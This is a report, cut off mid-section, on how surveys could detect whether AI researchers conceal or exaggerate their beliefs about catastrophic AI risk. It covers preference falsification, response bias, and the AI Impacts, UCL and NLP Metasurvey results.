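# Measuring what AI researchers privately believe about catastrophic risk

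## What it would mean for researchers to hide their views on AI risk

Catastrophic risk from AI is the chance that AI causes human extinction, permanent human disempowerment or harm on a comparable scale. Nobody can estimate this risk by counting past cases, as insurers do for house fires, so governments, journalists and the public rely heavily on the opinions of AI researchers. Interviews, open letters, posts and surveys record what researchers say, but researchers may have reasons to say something other than what they believe, such as keeping a job, protecting a reputation, complying with a contract or staying on good terms with friends. Whether such reasons distort what researchers say about catastrophic risk, and in which direction, is an empirical question.

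Jacob Coxon, who resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026, claims that many executives and senior researchers voice fear in private but "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*). This implies that public statements understate private worry. The same article reports the opposite charge from critics, who think Anthropic and its rival OpenAI play up the danger to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would suit them. That would mean public statements overstate private worry, or are at least partly motivated by money.

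Two of Coxon's colleagues quickly agreed in public that AI could cause human extinction, and Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counts at least four earlier occasions since 2023 on which more senior people said much the same. This is evidence against a general silence, but it doesn't test Coxon's claim that the same people speak differently in public and in private. To test that, someone would have to ask the same executives the same question in the same words twice, once for publication and once in confidence. The question would also have to ask for a number, because an executive who speaks publicly of "serious risks that we need to manage" and privately thinks the chance of extinction is 20% has softened her phrasing without saying anything false.

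### Statement, answer and belief

A researcher's public statement, her answer in a confidential survey and her actual belief can all differ. Suppose a professor tells a newspaper that extinction from AI is science fiction, but believes the chance is 10% and enters that figure in a confidential questionnaire. Her public statement is misleading, but an ordinary survey still records her belief correctly. If she suspected that the survey team might leak her answer and entered 1% instead, the survey would be wrong too.

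This matters for reading the evidence because most of the specialised survey methods test only for a gap between what people answer and what they believe. Survey researchers ask a direct question, which shows them each respondent's stated view, and compare the results with those of a method that hides each person's answer. The answer may be hidden in a count of items (the list experiment) or behind a chance device (randomised response and its variant, the crosswise model). The Bayesian truth serum instead scores answers and pays people in a way meant to reward honesty. If the direct and protected questions give the same result, respondents were probably candid with the survey researchers, though Coxon could still be right about the press.

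Private conversations also need careful interpretation, because people adjust what they say to their audience there too. Coxon heard from senior colleagues at a company where worry about AI is common. People there may overstate their worry for the same reason that they understate it to a reporter.

No survey method can uncover a belief that respondents hide from themselves. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, count respondents among their own audiences, since some people misreport to avoid admitting something to themselves. Suppose an engineer has talked himself into thinking the risk is 1% because he could not otherwise go to work. A coin toss can hide his answer from his employer, but he will sincerely report 1% under every method. Blair and colleagues also assume that each person has a single true value to report, which may not hold for many researchers.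 Someone who has never thought the matter through might say 2% one day and 10% the next without concealing anything.

### How private worry can stay hidden, and then surface

The economist Timur Kuran gave the best-known account of why people's public and private views differ. In *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989), he sought to explain why the French, Russian and Iranian revolutions surprised nearly everyone, including their leaders. He distinguished a person's private preference, the position she would take in a secret ballot, from her public preference, the one she conveys to others. Preference falsification means stating a view other than the one privately held because of expected social or professional consequences. Kuran was writing about political preferences, but people can falsify beliefs in the same way.

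In his model a person with private preference *x* chooses the public preference *y* that gives the highest value of

V(y | x) = R(y) + N(y | x).

R is the reputational benefit of being known to hold *y*, and it grows with the share of others who publicly side with that view. N is the satisfaction of integrity, and it shrinks as *y* moves away from *x*. The sum leaves out the effect of her statement on what society does, because Kuran assumed that one person's statement among very many has almost no effect. Since R depends on how many others have already spoken, each person has a threshold, a level of visible support at which she will switch sides. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) had already used an imaginary crowd of 100 potential rioters to show how much a group's behavior can depend on the exact distribution of such thresholds.

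His point applies equally to ten colleagues in a laboratory. Suppose that all ten privately consider the catastrophic risk serious and that none has said so. Each loses some integrity by staying silent: 10 points for the colleague who minds it most, 9 for the next, and so on down to 1. A colleague who speaks loses 10 points of reputation if nobody else has spoken, and one point less for each colleague who has. Each speaks once they would lose at least as many points by staying silent as by speaking. The first colleague speaks because both losses are 10. The loss from speaking then falls to 9, which equals the second colleague's loss from silence, so the second speaks too, and this continues until all ten have spoken.

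Suppose the second colleague minds silence slightly less, at 8 points instead of 9. The first colleague speaks and the penalty for speaking drops to 9, but nobody else is willing to accept it. A journalist would count one worried colleague in ten, although all ten are worried. Then the colleague who minded silence least takes a job elsewhere, where speaking carries no penalty, and speaks. With two on record, the penalty for the others falls to 8, and two more people speak. Four speakers bring it down to 6, which another two accept, and the count rises from six to eight to ten without anyone changing their opinion.

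So the number of people speaking up is poor evidence of the number who are worried. Kuran's diagrams include two societies that look the same from outside, because neither has any open opposition. In one, no rumour of hidden support could start a revolution. In the other, everyone would join the opposition if they believed that slightly more than 20% of people sided with it.

A sudden wave of concern among AI researchers need not be a cascade of this sort, though. Kuran treats private preferences as fixed, but beliefs respond to evidence, and a researcher who starts to sound alarmed after seeing a new AI model may simply have changed her mind. The assumption that one voice hardly matters also fits a doctoral student much better than the head of a frontier AI company (a company that develops the most capable general AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI). The head of such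 a company knows that a single sentence from them can influence governments and share prices.

Kuran's account also allows that people may exaggerate their views. Ayatollah Khomeini said publicly that the Shah was about to fall, but in the spring of 1978 he told close associates that the Shah would survive. Once a revolution looks likely to succeed, people who privately preferred the old order also join it, and Kuran argued that many later backdate their loss of faith in the old regime. The same could happen with AI researchers if open worry became the respectable position. Some would overstate their worry, and some would remember having been worried all along. Answers that researchers recorded before such a change are therefore much more reliable than their recollections after it.

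### Three errors that resemble one another

Kuran (1991) wrote in *Now out of Never* that East Europeans who hid their dislike of communism misled everyone, "including themselves", about the chance of a successful uprising. They knew their own views well enough but misjudged one another's. Miller (2023), in *A century of pluralistic ignorance*, reviews research on this condition, in which most members of a group misjudge what most other members believe. An AI example would be a conference where most people put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more, but most also think their colleagues consider it negligible. They would be wrong in their second-order beliefs, which are beliefs about what other people believe.

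Preference falsification can produce pluralistic ignorance, but so can seeing an unrepresentative part of the group. Miller describes a survey of students at Vassar College, a liberal institution, who overestimated how liberal their fellow students were. The researcher attributed this to a vocal minority of the most liberal students and staff, an explanation that doesn't require anyone to have lied about their views. AI researchers could make the same mistake if they judge their field by its most quotable members, whether those are the most or the least worried about AI risk. To detect this error, a survey has to ask researchers both for their own view and for their guess at their colleagues' average view.

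Sensitivity bias is the difference between people's answers to a survey question and their true answers that is caused by the question's sensitivity. Blair and colleagues write it as δ = π − π\*, where π is the share of respondents who report a view and π\* is the share who hold it. If half of all AI researchers thought catastrophe at least 10% likely and one in five of those denied thinking so, a survey would find 40%, and the bias would be −10 percentage points.

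Blair and colleagues argue that sensitivity bias arises only when four conditions hold: the respondent has some audience in mind, thinks that this audience can work out her answer, thinks that it prefers a particular answer, and expects to suffer for giving a different one. A researcher who is guarded with reporters may therefore well be frank in a survey, because her employer reads the newspapers but never sees the questionnaire. Blair and colleagues compared direct questions with three decades of list experiments and found that the bias is typically under 10 percentage points. The experiments covered topics such as vote buying, prejudice and support for authoritarian rulers, so the figure is only a sensible starting guess for AI researchers.

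Non-response bias arises when people who answer a survey hold different views from those who do not. Suppose 300 of 1,000 researchers are worried about catastrophe, and 30% of the worried reply to a survey but only 10% of the rest do. The survey team receives 90 worried answers and 70 unworried ones, and reports that 56% of the field is worried when the true figure is 30%. Every answer was honest, so no method that makes honest answers safer to give would correct the error. Non-response bias can also occur alongside dishonest answers, since Blair and colleagues point out that people may avoid a survey on a taboo subject because answering at all feels risky.

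### Which way the pressures might push

The pressures on AI researchers are, for now, hypotheses. Each of them implies something that a survey could find or fail to find.

In universities, the pressure to hide concern about AI risk probably comes from fear of seeming unserious. A young academic may worry about how hiring committees and grant reviewers would react to talk of human extinction, and keep her estimate low or to herself. If so, academics should give higher estimates in confidence than under their own names, and the difference should be largest among those without permanent posts. (Granovetter similarly expected teachers without tenure to wait for more colleagues to strike before joining them.) If named and confidential answers match at every career stage, that would count against the hypothesis. It may also be out of date in some departments, where dismissing the risk could now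 be the more awkward position.

Company employees plausibly face pressure both to understate and to overstate the risk. Their contracts may restrict what they can say, and a frank estimate of extinction risk is unwelcome publicity for an employer that wants to avoid lawsuits and hostile legislation. But alarm can also serve as advertising. Fortune (2026) reports that sceptics see the companies' warnings partly as a way to make their products seem all-powerful, and that Anthropic and OpenAI are both preparing to sell shares to the public. Employees who hold shares could have a financial motive to understate or overstate the risk, depending on which they think investors want to hear. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left before any of his equity vested and had nothing to gain from a higher valuation, which makes one motive for him to exaggerate less likely but is little evidence about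 the executives he described.

The two hypotheses about company staff predict opposite results. If staff soften their views, their confidential estimates should be higher than their public ones, and people who leave should sound more pessimistic once contracts and shares no longer bind them. If staff exaggerate, both differences should reverse. The comparison would have to include people who left for ordinary reasons, because those who resign in protest are not typical. It would also have to look beyond the average. If half the staff understate the risk by ten points and the other half overstate it by ten, the mean bias is zero even though everyone has misreported.

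In the AI safety community (the researchers, organisations and funders working to prevent AI catastrophes), the suspected pressure is to give higher estimates of the risk. A member who concluded that the risk was tiny might lose standing among friends and would find it harder to justify funding for their work. Lower estimates in confidence than in public would support the hypothesis, and equal estimates would count against it. High estimates alone would not show social pressure, because people who already think the risk is high are the most likely to join. Separating the two explanations would require recording people's estimates before they join and again some years later. Even then, estimates might rise because colleagues had persuaded them, perhaps with good arguments, in which case the higher estimates would be what they now believe.

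## Direct surveys of published AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has surveyed published AI researchers four times since 2016. Respondents answer in confidence, so the results should come closer to private opinion than interviews and open letters do. In each of the three published surveys, the median respondent put the chance of human extinction or a similarly bad outcome at 5% or more.

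### Asking for a probability

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) describes how the 2023 round was conducted. The team collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at six leading AI conferences and journals, and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. Of those addresses, 18,459 worked, and 2,778 people replied, a response rate of 15%. The team kept the invitation vague so that people's feelings about extinction would not affect whether they replied. It gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. The team also offered $50 to one pilot group and nothing to another. The paid group replied substantially more often, so the team offered $50 to everyone.

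Nearly every respondent gave two estimates of catastrophic risk. For the first, the team told them to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% probability among five outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad "(e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was 5% and the mean was 9%, and 38% of respondents gave it at least 10%.

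At the end of the survey, each respondent saw one of three more specific questions, chosen at random. All three began "What probability do you put on", named a cause, and described the result as "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| Cause named in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances" | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
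| "future AI advances", within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high figures. Depending on the wording, between 41% and 51% of respondents gave at least 10%.

Researchers asked about humanity being destroyed or disempowered through losing control of AI gave higher estimates than those asked about AI causing that outcome in any way. The same thing had happened in 2022. These estimates are inconsistent, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause the outcome, so it cannot be more probable than all of them together. Perhaps naming a definite cause makes the outcome easier to picture. Whatever the reason, many respondents were probably forming an estimate on the spot rather than reporting one they already had.

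The extinction estimates hardly changed between 2022 and 2023, even though the subject became more respectable. In those fourteen months, ChatGPT appeared and many of the field's best-known scientists signed a public statement that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. If researchers had been understating their confidential estimates because the subject seemed disreputable, their answers should have risen. The mean for "future AI advances" went from 15.7% to 16.2%, and the mean for an "extremely bad" outcome fell from 14% to 9%. Researchers may have become both more candid and more optimistic, so that the two effects cancelled out, and only 149 people had answered the "future AI advances" question in 2022. But the simpler explanation is that researchers had not been understating their estimates much in the first place.

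AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024, but the results still appear to be unpublished, so the latest available figures are from October 2023. AlexChalk (2025) asked for newer figures in a forum post, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, and Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replied that the 2024 results should be out soon.

### Asking for the biggest worry

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) seem to have reached the opposite conclusion in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026). They emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers online between January 2020 and February 2024. They offered no payment and kept the survey open for a month in the summer of 2024. Their reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the questionnaire, but they analysed answers from only 4,260 people, about 4% of those invited.

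One question was open-ended: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted 3,718 replies by hand into 51 categories, with up to three per reply, and put 3.4% of the replies under existential risk. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, adds in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the figure was the same in universities and in industry, and calls the results "a clear corrective to the media hype".

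The replies were spread across so many worries that none was very common. Malicious use came top with 10.6%. Besides existential risk, some other categories overlap with catastrophic risk: alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%). Adding these four to existential risk gives at most 12%. Even that is generous, because the team's example of a reply about advanced AI is "I think the most interesting one is AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI with roughly human-level ability in all areas).

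More importantly, the same person can answer both surveys honestly and fit both results. A lecturer might think that AI has a 10% chance of causing human extinction and is almost certain to flood the next election with fake videos. When AI Impacts asks her for a probability of extinction, she enters 10%. When UCL asks for her biggest worry, she writes "misinformation". She is then counted both in the large minority who give extinction at least a 10% chance and in the 97% who do not name it as their main worry.

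This pattern also appears in AI Impacts' data. Grace and colleagues also asked respondents how much concern each of eleven AI scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, and 86% said the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. The contrast between the two surveys is therefore not evidence that researchers conceal their views in either one.

The two teams disagree about which question is worth asking. O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking for probabilities treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and leaves them no room to frame risk differently. AI Impacts concedes that the forecasts are unreliable, but replies that policy rests on guesses about the future anyway. It also argues that even rough guesses from researchers can disprove the frequent assumption that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction. Both sides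 have a point, but a probability is far more useful than a ranking for detecting hidden beliefs, because a researcher's estimate of the chance of extinction could rise from 1% to 20% while misinformation remained her biggest worry.

Agree-or-disagree questions have a similar weakness. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed 1,090 people and heard back from 111. ("P(doom)" is slang for someone's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe.) About 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are "generally overstated". Those percentages add up to 120, so at least a fifth of the respondents must have agreed with both statements. The two answers are consistent, since someone who puts the risk at 3% and thinks newspapers treat it as 50% would agree with both, but neither answer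 reveals that person's 3% estimate.

Field's sample is also less representative than the other two. He wrote mostly to authors at one large conference, but added some of his own professional contacts and fellows of the AI safety programme that supported his work. His most useful finding here concerns knowledge of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same means, such as self-preservation. Some 63% of respondents had at most heard the name, and those who knew the concept were somewhat less likely to call the risks overstated (a correlation of −0.23). Field suggests that unfamiliarity causes scepticism, but worried people also have more reason to read about the subject.

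### Do researchers want to slow down?

All three teams also asked about the pace of AI development, and a newer survey seems to show a sharp change. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported on 7 November 2026 that more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. When the 2023 AI Impacts survey asked what pace of global progress over the next five years would make researchers most optimistic for humanity, 35% chose slower, 38% chose faster and 27% chose the current speed. In the UCL survey, which asked whether AI should be developed as quickly as possible, O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers who thought AGI was inevitable were much more likely to agree.

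These figures should not be read as a trend. Sandle's summary omits who ran the new survey, how many people answered and what exactly they read, and any of these could explain a difference of fifteen or twenty points. Researchers recruited at a safety workshop would answer differently from a cross-section of conference authors. The wording matters too, because someone who would be happier with "somewhat slower" progress worldwide may not want any government to stop a project. A person can also want a slowdown to protect jobs or elections while thinking extinction very unlikely. A single survey could not show whether researchers had changed their minds since 2023 or had only become more willing to speak.

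### Who replies and who does not

With response rates of 15%, 4% and 10%, a reader may well wonder about the people who did not answer. A little algebra shows how much they could matter. Let *s* be the share of respondents who are worried, and let *k* be how many times likelier a worried researcher is to reply than an unworried one. The true share of worried researchers is then

p = s / (s + k(1 − s)).

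*Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) presented the 2023 results on a forum, where one commenter dismissed them because leading medical journals refuse surveys with response rates below about 60%. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano replied that about 40% of respondents had given extinction or something similar at least a 10% chance, and that the true share would be 18% if worried researchers were three times as likely to reply. He thought so large a difference implausible because the invitation was vague and the biggest differences in response between demographic groups were about 1.5-fold. If worried researchers were 1.5 times as likely to reply, the true share would be 31%. If unworried researchers were 1.5 times as likely to reply, it would be 50%.

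Non-response cannot explain the gap between AI Impacts and UCL. By the same formula, it could have reduced 40% to 3.4% only if worried researchers were about nineteen times less likely than others to answer UCL's email. The difference in the questions explains the gap much better.

Several pieces of evidence, some of them weak, suggest that *k* is not far from 1 in the AI Impacts surveys. The best is that respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment, which AI Impacts points out is the same as for the whole sample. Such people are unlikely to have spent a quarter of an hour on a questionnaire to raise the alarm, so it is hard to argue that activists produced the headline figure. But people who find the subject silly may still have stayed away.

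Those who had thought a lot gave a median of 9%. The paper's other comparison by amount of thought is unreliable because two tables in the appendix contradict each other. In one, 71% of the people who had thought a lot gave an extremely bad outcome a probability above 10%. The next table lists the same group's median for that outcome as 5%, but the median would have to be above 10% if the first table were right.

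Grace also sent the 2022 invitation under different names and logos, including those of Oxford University, AI Impacts and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation known for its alarm about AI. Between 8% and 9% of people replied whichever logos they saw. AI Impacts says this was not a careful experiment, because Grace was changing other parts of the email at the same time and using more of whatever seemed to work. The test also measured only how many people replied. A logo that attracted fifty worried researchers and put off fifty sceptics would distort the results without changing the response rate.

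In 2024 the team gave people who declined to take part a link where they could explain why. Of the tens of thousands invited, only twelve did. Two of them said, among other reasons, that they wanted to prevent effects they expected from such research, including support for slowing AI and attention to long-term risks at the expense of present problems. AI Impacts concludes that objections of this kind might account for about 10% of non-respondents, and considers even that unlikely. But even if the twelve were a random sample, a standard 95% confidence interval for the share with such objections would run from about 2% to 48%.

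About 58% of respondents in 2023 gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 5%. Sceptics who declined to respond would lower that share. Suppose that one non-respondent in ten declined out of scepticism and would have answered below 5%, and that the other non-respondents resemble the respondents. The share falls to 53%, and the median stays at 5%. If one in six were sceptics, the share would be just under half and the median would fall below 5%. If half of non-respondents were sceptics, a third of the field would still answer at least 5%. The median is therefore a little sensitive to missing sceptics, but worry would be rare only if an extraordinarily large share of non-respondents were sceptics.

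### Three critics of the survey

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* interviewed three researchers who received the 2023 invitation and were unhappy with the survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He said that many of them took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and he objected to being told to assume that machines will one day outperform people at everything. He is a clear example of a sceptic who stayed away because of his opinions. AI Impacts reports that only about 15% of people who look at the questions leave without answering any, which limits how many could have done the same. That figure excludes sceptics who remembered an earlier round and never opened the link.

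Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, also did not respond to the survey, but her reason was unrelated to risk. She rarely answers strangers who ask her to do more work, and she suspected that the survey would therefore attract junior people who get fewer emails. She also criticised the choice of venues, which left out the main conferences on AI ethics. That is a fair objection to calling the sample "AI researchers" without qualification, and a higher response rate would not fix the problem.

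Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and regretted it. He complained that the questions invited "baseless speculation about human extinction" without any explanation of how it would happen, and that such talk distracts from urgent present problems. The survey team counted his answers, so the data include at least some people who dislike the subject.

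Grace replied in Scientific American that there should be at least one survey of whether most AI researchers think existential risk is a concern, without excluding other concerns. The magazine also noted that some of AI Impacts' funding comes from organisations connected with effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that takes AI extinction seriously. Grace answered that beliefs within AI Impacts vary more than people think, and that she had written one of the best pieces against the idea that AI will drive humanity extinct. AI Impacts adds that much of the survey money goes to respondents, to reduce non-response bias, and that it would be strange to pay for that and then bias the results on purpose. These replies don't address Dietterich's other complaint, that most respondents do not carry out a careful risk analysis. He is surely right, but a survey of beliefs has to include those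 formed without careful analysis.

### How much the answer format matters

The most serious doubt about the 5% figure comes from a 2023 experiment in which Ezra Karger and colleagues asked college graduates, rather than AI researchers, to estimate existential risks from AI. Some answered in the usual way. Others first saw examples of very unlikely events, such as being killed by lightning (1 in 300,000), and then answered in the form "1 in X". Grace and colleagues report that the second group's estimates were nearly six orders of magnitude lower. A drop of six full orders of magnitude would turn 5% into 1 in 20 million.

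One possible explanation is that people asked for a percentage think in whole numbers between 0 and 100, and write "5" when they mean "very unlikely". If so, the AI Impacts medians would greatly overstate what researchers believe. But the examples may themselves have biased answers downward. Someone who has just read about lightning may feel that extinction must be rarer still, with no better reason for the new number than for the old one. The experimenters changed the examples and the answer format together, so the result doesn't show which change mattered.

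AI Impacts gives several reasons for thinking that the effect is small among its respondents. A researcher who meant one in a million would most naturally enter 0% or 1%. Many respondents entered 10%, 20% or more, and they are unlikely to have all meant minute probabilities. If seeing examples of rare events cut people's estimates so drastically, researchers who have thought a lot about AI's effects should also give lower figures than the rest, but they give somewhat higher ones. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment, either. These arguments are reasonable, but trying the "1 in X" format on a random half of AI researchers would be much more convincing.

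Wording affects AI researchers' answers on other subjects. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. Among others asked about every *occupation*, the date was 2116. The two questions differed in other ways too, but a gap of almost seventy years between such similar events suggests that many respondents had no settled forecast. A test for concealment could therefore mislead if researchers answered a direct question in percentages and a protected one in some other format, because the change of format alone could produce a difference much larger than any effect of embarrassment.

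### Testimony of stigma

Few academics have described keeping quiet about catastrophic risk, which makes it harder to assess the belief that they do. There is more evidence that the subject attracts scorn.

The evidence for the years before 2023 is indirect. AI Impacts writes that people often assumed or said that nobody working in AI was worried about existential risk, yet its 2016 and 2022 respondents already gave medians of 5% or more. Worried academics may have been keeping their opinions to themselves. But a researcher who has scarcely thought about extinction, and would say 5% if asked, can also go years without mentioning it and not be hiding anything.

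Scorn for concerns about catastrophic risk is documented from 2023 onward. Dietterich and van Erven disparaged the subject in a national magazine under their own names, which they probably would not have done if dismissing it could badly damage their careers. Field describes an online debate that has become tribal, with "doomer" used as an insult. In the 2023 survey, 55% of those asked thought that people's concerns about future AI risks were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. A doctoral student who knew that most of her seniors thought this would have some reason to keep quiet about any concerns of her own. However, hundreds of respondents let Grace and colleagues thank them by name, so they at least were not embarrassed to have taken part.

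The most relevant testimony is second-hand. The commenter who criticised the response rate in Grace's forum thread had discussed the previous survey with a computer science professor who was sympathetic to worries about AI risk. The professor said that the results did not match the level of concern in conversations with friends and colleagues. This could be because researchers are franker in a confidential survey than in conversation, because worried researchers were more likely to reply to the survey, or because the professor's friends were unusually unconcerned. Christiano said in the same thread that his impression of academic opinion broadly agreed with the survey.

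There is fair evidence that some academics look down on the subject of catastrophic risk from AI, but very little that this changes what others say. If an academic described, under her own name, a time she gave a lower risk estimate than she believed, and explained why, that would be much better evidence. Even a dozen such accounts would not show how common this is, since the people who came forward would not be a random sample.

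### What confidential direct questions can settle

These surveys are strong evidence against the claim that AI researchers privately regard the risk of catastrophe as negligible. They can also track changes in stated views if the wording and the population stay the same.

These surveys cannot show how many researchers speak differently in public, because none of the teams compared confidential answers with the same people's public statements. Grace and colleagues found a median of 5% among both academics and industry researchers. This match is only weak evidence that neither group is under special pressure, because it reflects only what researchers tell a survey team, and most authors in industry do not work on the most advanced models.

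A direct question also cannot test whether respondents were frank with the survey team. AI Impacts sent each person a private link and a payment, so a respondent could have suspected that her answers would be linked to her name despite the promise of anonymity. Any resulting error could go in either direction. Someone who feared that her department might see her answer could lower it, while someone who recognised AI Impacts and wanted to be agreeable could raise it. To test whether respondents were frank, the team would have had to use one of the protected methods, such as a list experiment, with a random half of them.

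## Language researchers predicting their colleagues' opinions

The professor who thought AI Impacts' results did not match the talk among colleagues was comparing a survey with an impression of colleagues' opinions. In May and June 2022, a team based mostly at New York University measured such impressions among researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language and produced today's chatbots. The team called its survey the NLP Community Metasurvey and reported the results in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2023). They borrowed the idea from the philosophers David Bourget and David Chalmers, who suspected that a field's received wisdom reflects what most people think most people think.

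### Who answered, and what they were asked

Respondents read 32 statements about their field and marked each one "agree", "weakly agree", "weakly disagree" or "disagree". They had no neutral option but could decline to answer or call the question ill-posed. After each set of statements, they guessed what share of the target group would agree at least weakly, choosing from five ranges that ran from 0–20% to 80–100%.

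The target group was everyone who had published at least two papers in the previous three years at venues of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main professional body in NLP. About 6,300 people qualified, and 327 of them, or about 5%, completed the questionnaire. Responses from people outside the group brought the total to 480.

AI Impacts wrote to a fixed list of people, but this team mostly advertised for volunteers. In a longer preprint, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) describe posting on Twitter and Slack, emailing ACL members, handing out stickers at a conference in Dublin and writing personally to 568 prolific authors. They promised to give $10 to charity for each respondent. About 37% of respondents had heard of the survey through Twitter. Americans made up 58% of the sample but only 35% of ACL members, and 73% of respondents worked in universities. The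 survey closed about five months before ChatGPT appeared, so its percentages are out of date, but its method and the kinds of mistake respondents made are still useful.

### Right about catastrophe, wrong about much else

One statement was that decisions by AI systems could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". Of those who took a side, 36% agreed. The researchers' average guess for that figure was 37%.

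The gap between actual and predicted agreement is

G = A − P,

where A is the percentage who agree and P is the average guess, with each range counted as its midpoint. Suppose that six researchers in ten agree with a statement. Three of the ten guess 0–20%, four guess 20–40%, two guess 40–60% and one guesses 60–80%. Then P = (3×10 + 4×30 + 2×50 + 1×70) / 10 = 32, and G = 60 − 32 = +28 points. A positive gap means that the view is more common than people think. The table compares the catastrophe statement with the five largest errors that Michael and colleagues found.

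| Statement, in brief | Agreed | Average guess | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war | 36% | 37% | −1 |
| Scaling up existing techniques could solve practically any important NLP problem | 17% | 47% | −30 |
| NLP should draw more on neighbouring sciences | 82% | 53% | +29 |
| The field focuses too much on benchmark scores | 88% | 65% | +23 |
| Better data and accuracy could solve the main ethical problems | 25% | 47% | −22 |
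| Industry will produce the most-cited papers | 86% | 64% | +22 |

The gap of −1 is evidence that NLP researchers were not hiding much worry from one another in 2022. If worried researchers had kept quiet, their colleagues should have underestimated how many were worried, as in Kuran's account of Eastern Europe.

But the evidence is weaker than it looks. Respondents predicted how colleagues would *answer*, so a researcher who expected her colleagues to play down their worries in the survey would have lowered her guess. If they did play them down, the predictions would match the answers even though everyone had concealed something. The statement was also vague. Michael and colleagues note that "plausible" can mean anything from possible to likely, and that respondents imagined very different events. Some found it ridiculous that anyone would hand an AI the "big red button", while others thought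 a faulty AI warning could be disastrous in a tense enough crisis. And 23% of respondents thought both that a catastrophe was plausible and that the future impact of NLP would be good, so many who agreed with the statement were probably not very alarmed.

Many individual guesses were also far off even when the average guess was accurate. On whether governments should regulate NLP, the average guess was 35%, fairly close to the actual 41%, but Michael and colleagues report that 31% of respondents guessed under 20%. In general, individuals guessed badly. When the team grouped respondents by how confident they were in their guesses, the average error ran from 18.5 points among the "slightly confident" to 20.9 among the "completely confident". Going by the published results, choosing 40–60% for every statement would have given an average error of about 17 points, lower than any group's.

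### How honest people misjudge their field

A large gap shows pluralistic ignorance if the respondents are typical of the field. It doesn't show that anyone lied, because several innocent processes also produce gaps.

A vocal minority may have misled NLP researchers, as at Vassar College. In 2022, enthusiastic advocates argued that scaling would solve nearly everything, and researchers who read them every day could easily have taken them for half the field. Something similar may have happened with the ACL's rules on anonymous review, which restricted how early authors could share papers. People argued fiercely about the rules on Twitter. Respondents guessed that 51% of colleagues supported the rules, but 63% did.

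Public tone can mislead in the same way. The forum post *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* describes the tone of machine-learning researchers online as "wildly out of step" with surveys in which about half of them gave existential catastrophe at least a 10% chance. A commenter doubted that the survey data supported this inference. A reader who judged the field by its tone would underestimate how likely researchers think catastrophe is, even if nobody was concealing their views.

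People also know an unrepresentative set of colleagues. Half of the respondents agreed that NLP would need explicit linguistic structure to solve some important problems, but the figure was 65% among women and 42% among men. The average guess was 38%, much closer to the figure for men. Many people may hear more from men because men are the majority in the field.

Another possible explanation is projection, the habit of assuming that others think as we do. Suppose everyone believes that 60% of the field shares their own view, whatever it is. The average guess would then be 0.17 × 60 + 0.83 × 40 = 43% for a statement that 17% support, and 56% for one that 82% support. The actual average guesses for the scaling and neighbouring-sciences statements, which had those levels of support, were 47% and 53%, so a little projection could account for most of the two largest errors in the survey. It would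 not explain the catastrophe statement, where the same rule gives 47% and respondents guessed 37%. Uncertainty alone would produce much the same pattern, because people who have no idea tend to guess near the middle. On 23 of the 32 statements, the average guess was closer to 50% than the true figure was.

Finally, the sample may be unrepresentative, and the guesses may be right about the field as a whole. Respondents guessed that 61% of colleagues thought private firms had too much influence over NLP, and 77% of the sample agreed. Agreement was 82% among academics and 58% among people in industry. If half the field worked in industry, agreement across the field would be about 70%, and nearly half of the gap would disappear. This explanation doesn't work for the statement about neighbouring sciences, because even in industry 68% agreed with it.

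Some of the gaps could still exist because researchers keep their views to themselves. Two-thirds of respondents agreed that most NLP research was of "dubious scientific value", but on average they guessed that 48% would. Michael and colleagues suggest that critics may be reluctant to say this publicly, or that people hear the critics and wrongly dismiss them as unusual. To tell which explanation is right, the team would have had to ask those who agreed whether they had ever said so publicly.

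### Can guesses about colleagues replace a respondent's own answer?

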